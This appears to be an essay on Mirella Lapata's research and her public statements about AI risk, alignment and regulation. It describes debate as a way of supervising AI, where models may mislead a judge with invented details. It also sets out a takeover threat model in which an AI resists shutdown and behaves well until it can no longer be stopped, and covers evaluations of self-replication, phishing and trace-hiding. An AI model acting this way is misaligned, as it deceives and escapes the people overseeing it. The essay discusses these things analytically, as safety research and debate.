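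The 2021 plan was to replace one large, uniform network with a set of specialised modules. The modules would learn together, without experts labelling each step of the reasoning, and the resulting system would be better at explaining its decisions. The plan also included a theory of what it means for a neural network to reason.

Most of the group's recent work instead builds on general-purpose language models. The group still uses modules, but in a looser form. In *Agents' Room* (2025), for example, several separate language models, rather than parts of one network, each handle part of writing a story. None of the titles on Lapata's publication list for 2024–2026 mentions the promised theory, though the fellowship runs until 2027. The group has kept more closely to its aim of training reasoning without expert labels, which two studies from 2025 pursue in different ways.

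### Learning to plan a chapter

Many AI developers improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but a chapter of a novel has no correct version to check against. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) instead scored plans against chapters that human authors had written.

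The study used 30 books published in 2024 or later, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. For each chapter, the model gets an outline of the book, a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan. A second, unchanging copy of the model then measures how much the plan helps it predict the author's real chapter.

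The measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual words a higher probability. The improvement, as a percentage, is

*I* = (1 − perplexity with the plan ÷ perplexity without it) × 100

A plan's reward depends on the percentage by which it lowers perplexity. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 for one below 1%, 0.9 for one below 2%, and 1 above that. For example, a plan that lowers perplexity from 20 to 19.7, or by 1.5%, receives a reward of 0.9. Before training, the main 7-billion-parameter model's plans made its predictions very slightly worse on average.

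To test the result, people who worked in creative writing compared pairs of generated chapters. They preferred the trained model's chapters to those written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to those written with an untrained model's plan 64.7% of the time. The gain was large for creativity (81.2% against no plan) but absent for characters (46.7%). Each comparison used only 20 judgements, so the 64.7% could easily be due to chance. In early trials, people almost always preferred the human author's chapter to any of the models'.

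The method assumes that a plan which makes the real chapter more likely is also a good plan. The improvement in likelihood correlated with human preferences at 0.33 over 60 comparisons, which is some evidence for this. But the method can undervalue originality, because a good plan that takes the story in a different direction from the real chapter may get no reward.

### Debates in front of a blind judge

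*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) addresses a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably behave as people want. People may soon have to supervise systems that know more than they do. One proposal is to have two such systems debate before a less knowledgeable judge, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

In this study, models that can process images debated each other, and a text-only language model judged the debates. Four models answered questions about pictures, including charts and college-level problems. Whenever two disagreed, each defended its own answer for two rounds. In earlier studies, researchers had often assigned a debater a side, whether or not it had chosen that answer. The judge read both models' descriptions of the image and their arguments, rated the arguments for qualities such as relevance and consistency,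 and chose an answer.

The table shows accuracy on the disputed questions. In "consultancy", a single model tries to persuade the judge, who asks it questions.

| Model | Alone | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 59.3% | 46.5% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 58.7% | 51.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 58.6% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 60.5% | 59.9% |

Debate helped the weakest model most and was barely better than consultancy for the strongest. These figures exclude all questions on which the models agreed, so the gain over a whole test would be smaller. When one debater was far better than the other, debate could do worse than the better model alone. In consultancy, most models persuaded the judge much more often than they were right.

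Adhikari and Lapata then trained models on the judge's written reasoning, without giving them any correct answers. On questions the models hadn't trained on, average accuracy rose from 45.3% to 52.1% for an older model that had not debated, and from 63.2% to 67.5% for LLaVA-OneVision.

They present this as a weaker model supervising stronger ones, but the judge was weaker only because it couldn't see images. It had about 32 billion parameters, compared with the debaters' 7 billion, and its developers had trained it to reason, so some of the gain may have come from its own ability. It also couldn't check a description against the image, and the paper warns that an eloquent model could mislead it with invented details.

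### Work in 2026

Lapata's University of Edinburgh homepage lists 14 papers for 2026, six with "reasoning" in the title, compared with one of 16 in 2024. Books, stories and films remain a favourite subject. *Think Before you Write* (2026), for instance, uses questions and answers to guide a model's reasoning about characters in books.

Long texts are still difficult for models. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2026) starts from the finding that models answer questions better from a short text containing the necessary evidence than from the full document, even though the reasoning is the same. It uses the short texts to train models to handle the full documents, which improved their answers across several model families. The method needs a suitable short text for each training question, and producing these automatically is still future work.

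Two other papers, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025, published in a journal in 2026) and *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Predictive Embeddings* (2026), are about latent reasoning, in which a model does some or all of its intermediate steps in vectors instead of words. This can save computing time, but people can't read those steps, which makes it harder to meet the fellowship's original aim of building AI that can explain its decisions.

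## Public statements on AI risk, alignment and regulation

Lapata's fullest public statement on the dangers of AI is *What Is Generative AI And How Does It Work*, a lecture she gave to a general audience at the Royal Institution in London in September 2023. The Royal Institution, a science charity, organised it with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

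The lecture was the first of three for adults, held in the theatre and online. According to the Royal Institution, Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Turing Institute, was to cover risks such as disinformation and harassment in the second, and Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford was to discuss the future of the technology in the third. Lapata's main job was to explain how the technology works. She spent about eight of her 46 minutes on harms and the future, and only the last three on whether AI will kill everyone.

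The organisers' page dates the lecture to 22 September, but the video's description gives 29 September. The earlier date is more likely, because the organisers restated it after the event. The video came out on 12 October and has more than 1.4 million views. A separate video contains her answers to the audience's questions.

### "Just a tool"

Lapata told the audience that generative AI is "just a tool" and not a new one. Google Translate (2006) and Apple's voice assistant Siri (2011) both produce new text or speech. ChatGPT does far more, but it is still a language model that predicts the next words. To train it, developers take sentences from a huge text collection, hide the endings, have the model predict the missing words, and adjust it when its predictions are wrong.

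To give a sense of scale, she worked out the size of a toy network with five inputs, two middle layers of eight and four units, and three outputs. Each unit after the inputs has one weight for every unit in the layer before it, plus one correction term, which gives

(5 × 8 + 8) + (8 × 4 + 4) + (4 × 3 + 3) = 99

adjustable numbers, or parameters. She put GPT-4, then the newest model from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, at one trillion.

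She also cast doubt on fears about the technology by pointing to its simplicity. She said the models are "kind of dumb" because developers even have to add a special symbol to tell them where a sentence ends, and that talk of AI taking over the world made her think, "Really?" This argument is weak because the symbol is a formatting convention, and a simple training task doesn't limit what a model can learn from it. Her own lecture included evidence of this, since she showed that models gained abilities such as translation and reading comprehension as they grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters.

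A model that predicts text can also act if a computer runs some of that text as commands. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes putting a model in a loop that repeatedly prompts it for its next action, carries out that action on a computer and gives it the result.

In October 2022, a year before the lecture and shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Lapata called reasoning "a skill that machines still lack" in Research Live's interview *Mirella Lapata in seven*. She meant combining information from different sources and applying past experience to radically different problems. Language models have since become much better at reasoning. In the same interview, she correctly predicted more work on answering questions about whole books and summarizing them. She also said the field had already done things she wouldn't have thought possible ten years earlier.

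### Alignment as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Lapata introduced alignment as the practical problem of getting AI systems to behave as people want. A model trained only to continue text may have useful skills, but it doesn't "reliably use those skills to do the things we want". She called the problem very important and said it "will not leave us for the future".

Her standard for success came from Askell and colleagues, who proposed in 2021 that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. She called this "the bare minimum". She gave the fullest definitions in *Large Language Models* (Lapata, 2023), her slides for a near-identical talk. A helpful model follows instructions and asks questions when a request is unclear. An honest one gives accurate information and admits its uncertainties and limitations. A harmless one avoids toxic or biased answers and refuses to assist in dangerous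 activities.

Developers work towards this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They first show the model a couple of thousand instructions with good responses. Then they ask people to choose the better answer from each of many pairs, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. For the question "What causes the seasons?", people should prefer "the tilt of the Earth's axis" to a remark that change is part of life.

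In a live demonstration in 2023, Lapata asked ChatGPT for a short song about relativity, and it wrote a long one. "It is not helpful," she said. "And this has been fine-tuned." When it listed the places where Alan Turing had studied, she told the audience she didn't know whether the list was true and said "this is the problem".

That remark points to a limit of training on preferences, which works only if the people choosing can recognise the better answer. That is easy for an answer about the seasons but hard for a long proof or a large program. In 2025 her group studied a version of this problem by having models debate in front of a judge that couldn't see the evidence. In her slides she also asks whose wishes a model should follow and how anyone should determine them. She left both questions open, though they matter whenever users want incompatible things.

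### Harms in the present

Most of the harms Lapata described were already happening. For example, Google had published an answer from its chatbot Bard that credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. The astrophysicist Grant Tremblay pointed out that astronomers had taken one in 2004. Google's parent company then lost about $100 billion in market value, which Lapata blamed on the error.

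She expected bias to persist because developers can't realistically control everything in the web text they train on. One of her examples, that ChatGPT still listed Rishi Sunak as chancellor when he was already prime minister, shows out-of-date information rather than bias. Newer training text would correct that, but it wouldn't remove prejudice. A better example was that ChatGPT told a joke about men but refused to tell one about women. She attributed this inconsistency to fine-tuning meant to make the model harmless.

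Her examples of fakes were a student's blog written with ChatGPT, a song imitating the rappers Drake and The Weeknd, and an image of Donald Trump's supposed arrest. She said that "some jobs will be lost", especially in repetitive writing, but was less sure about Goldman Sachs's figure of 300 million. Her caution was right, because the bank had estimated how many jobs AI could partly or wholly automate, not how many people would lose their jobs.

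Lapata said that a ChatGPT query used 100 times as much energy as a Google search, and that training Meta's Llama 2 model had produced 539 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Later estimates for an ordinary text query are far lower, but total energy use has become a bigger concern because many more people now use AI.

### Superintelligence and climate change

Lapata said she didn't think "these evil computers" would "come and kill us all". She drew on the views of Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web. He thought it was hard to make claims about a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, because nobody knows what it would look like. He also thought there would probably be many intelligent systems, most of them useful and some in the hands of people who want to do harm. Limiting that harm seemed easier to him than preventing such systems from existing.

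Not knowing what superintelligence would look like is as good a reason to distrust confident reassurance as it is to distrust confident predictions of disaster. If a company knew as little about a new drug, regulators would demand tests before anyone took it. Berners-Lee also acknowledges danger in his second thought. In the wording on Lapata's slide, he assumes that rogue systems will exist and that people will be able to contain the damage.

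Lapata then asked whether AI or climate change was the bigger threat to mankind, and answered that "climate change is gonna wipe us all before the AI becomes super intelligent". Even if she ranked them correctly, the risk from AI could still be large. If climate change had a 10% chance of ending civilisation and AI a 5% chance, AI would still be one of the gravest dangers people face.

Taken literally, her answer is also a forecast about timing, but she gave no date for superintelligence. Mainstream climate science projects severe and widespread harm, but not human extinction in the coming decades. She was probably speaking loosely to a general audience, and meant that climate change is already under way and deserves more of their worry. That is a reasonable view about priorities, but it doesn't settle how much work AI risk deserves, since governments can pay for both.

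Some of the field's best-known researchers disagreed with her. In May 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). One signatory was Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make today's language models possible. In October, he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, joined a further letter, which The Next Web covered shortly before an international AI summit in Britain (*‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics*, 2023).

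The case for taking extinction seriously can start from Lapata's own account of alignment. Companies are building more capable systems and letting them act with less supervision, although nobody can yet make these systems reliably do what people want. If one ended up with a slightly wrong goal, it would have reason to seek money, computing power and protection from being switched off, because these help achieve almost any goal. If it could also plan better than people, it might behave well until they could no longer stop it. None of this requires the system to be evil. Because people might not get a second chance, they can't safely wait for proof of the danger.

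Lapata could reply that every step in this argument is uncertain. Early systems that tried to gain resources or avoid shutdown would probably do it clumsily, which would give developers time to notice and correct them. They would also depend on data centres and power supplies that people run. Errors, fakes and lost jobs already affect people and need attention. Her position is close to that of a 2023 BCS open letter with more than 1,300 signatories, which states that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity". Fortune (2023) reported that the letter's supporters wanted a code of conduct, international collaboration and strong regulation.

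This reply is a good argument that extinction isn't inevitable, and perhaps that it is unlikely. But it can't justify ruling extinction out, because it depends on early failures being visible and on companies acting on them even when that costs money. It also depends on what AI systems can do, and Lapata offered only one test result on that point.

### The test that GPT-4 failed

Lapata told her audience that the "Australian Research Council" had looked into whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and behave like a machine from the movies. She said GPT-4 had failed every test, including setting up an open-source language model on a new server, and concluded that it "cannot do this."

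The tester was the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, not the Australian Research Council, a government body that funds research and has the same initials. The wrong name also appears on Lapata's slides, so the mistake was hers and not a transcriber's.

OpenAI had given the center early versions of GPT-4 before releasing the model. Besides the server task, the testers tried to get it to carry out a phishing attack against a particular person and to hide its traces on a computer. OpenAI reported that the model was "ineffective" at replicating itself. But it called the results preliminary, and the testers could neither fine-tune the model for the tasks nor try the final version, which had improvements relevant to some of the earlier versions' weaknesses. The early versions' failure with certain tools doesn't show that GPT-4 could never replicate itself, still less that later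 models couldn't.

The testers saw a need to keep measuring such results. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, the center's own report on this kind of test, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, studies autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability of a system to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. The researchers believed this ability could have "wide-reaching and hard-to-anticipate consequences", and that forecasting it would help people decide on security measures.

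Later evidence is less reassuring than the 2023 result. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported from tests up to early 2025 that their leading models were still far from replicating themselves. That year, other researchers reported that AI agents had made working copies of themselves in controlled tests. In *RepliBench*, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, call uncontrollable replication "a critical safety risk" and break it into separate skills. One of their tasks is to deploy a copy of an agent across several machines and check that the copy can do the same job. The tests run in a sealed environment, with simulated payment and cloud services where possible.

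In 2025, models could do many of these tasks separately, but that doesn't prove a model could do all of them in sequence on the open internet while people tried to stop it. Still, the server task that Lapata cited is now routine for AI coding agents, so the GPT-4 result is no longer good evidence that AI can't replicate itself.

### Regulation

Lapata ended by predicting that "regulation is coming", because governments have strongly regulated risky technologies in the past, such as nuclear energy. The comparison suggests that she took AI's risks more seriously than her joke about evil computers implied.

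The prediction has partly come true. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, with specific duties for companies that make general-purpose models. It is less clear whether such rules can work as well as nuclear regulation. Nuclear plants are large and few, and they need materials that governments can track. Anyone can copy a finished AI model in minutes if its developer has published it. Training the largest models is easier to oversee, because it takes enormous computing power. Lapata put the cost of GPT-4 at $100 million and said few organisations could afford that. History is also less comforting than she suggested, because safety rules have often followed accidents, which would be too late if people couldn't recover from the first serious one.

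Lapata had earlier belonged to the Machine Learning Working Group of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, from November 2015 to December 2017. The project's 2017 report, *Machine Learning*, recommended handling most problems sector by sector, such as through existing rules for medicine or transport, rather than creating one framework for every use. This position is milder than the nuclear comparison, but the report was a joint work that predates large language models, so it is weak evidence of her own opinion.

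### Statements since 2023

Lapata doesn't appear to have publicly revised her view of extinction risk. Her statements from 2024 to 2026 are about other subjects and are mostly hopeful. As an interim co-director of Edinburgh's Generative AI Laboratory, she co-signed the foreword to its *Annual Report 2024/25*, which expresses optimism about AI's potential to "improve lives, and shape a better future". The laboratory also announced that the BBC technology programme *Click* had interviewed her about AI and the future of jobs.

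Her description of the technology has shifted, though. In the abstract of a talk on story writing, she proposes replacing a single language model with "a society of agents", each pursuing its own goals while collaborating on a story. She argues that this approach solves problems better and is more inclusive and easier to explain. Her University of Edinburgh homepage now lists models that "plan and execute multi-step tasks" among her interests. "Just a tool" no longer describes such systems well, although agents that write fiction are fairly harmless.

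She has been more consistent about the design of neural networks. In 2023 Lapata called the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, "the king of architectures". She then complained that nobody was working on new architectures and that the field had lost its "pluralism", which she called "a bit sad". She was exaggerating, because some researchers were publishing alternatives at the time. But her complaint was consistent with her 2021 fellowship, which aimed at a new class of neural network models.

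She can pursue this further at the SOFAIR Lab, which she described in the University of Edinburgh's June 2026 announcement as an opportunity "to rethink the foundations of AI from first principles". She wants to ask which architectures, data and learning principles would make AI more reliable, transparent and widely accessible. In 2023 she mainly regretted the lack of variety, but she now gives practical reasons for seeking it.

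The lab's commitment to open technology is also relevant to her views on harm and regulation. Open models let outside researchers look for faults. They are also available to the people "that want to do harm" whom she mentioned in 2023, and a government can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. In her SOFAIR statement, she argues for openness but doesn't say how regulators should handle these risks.
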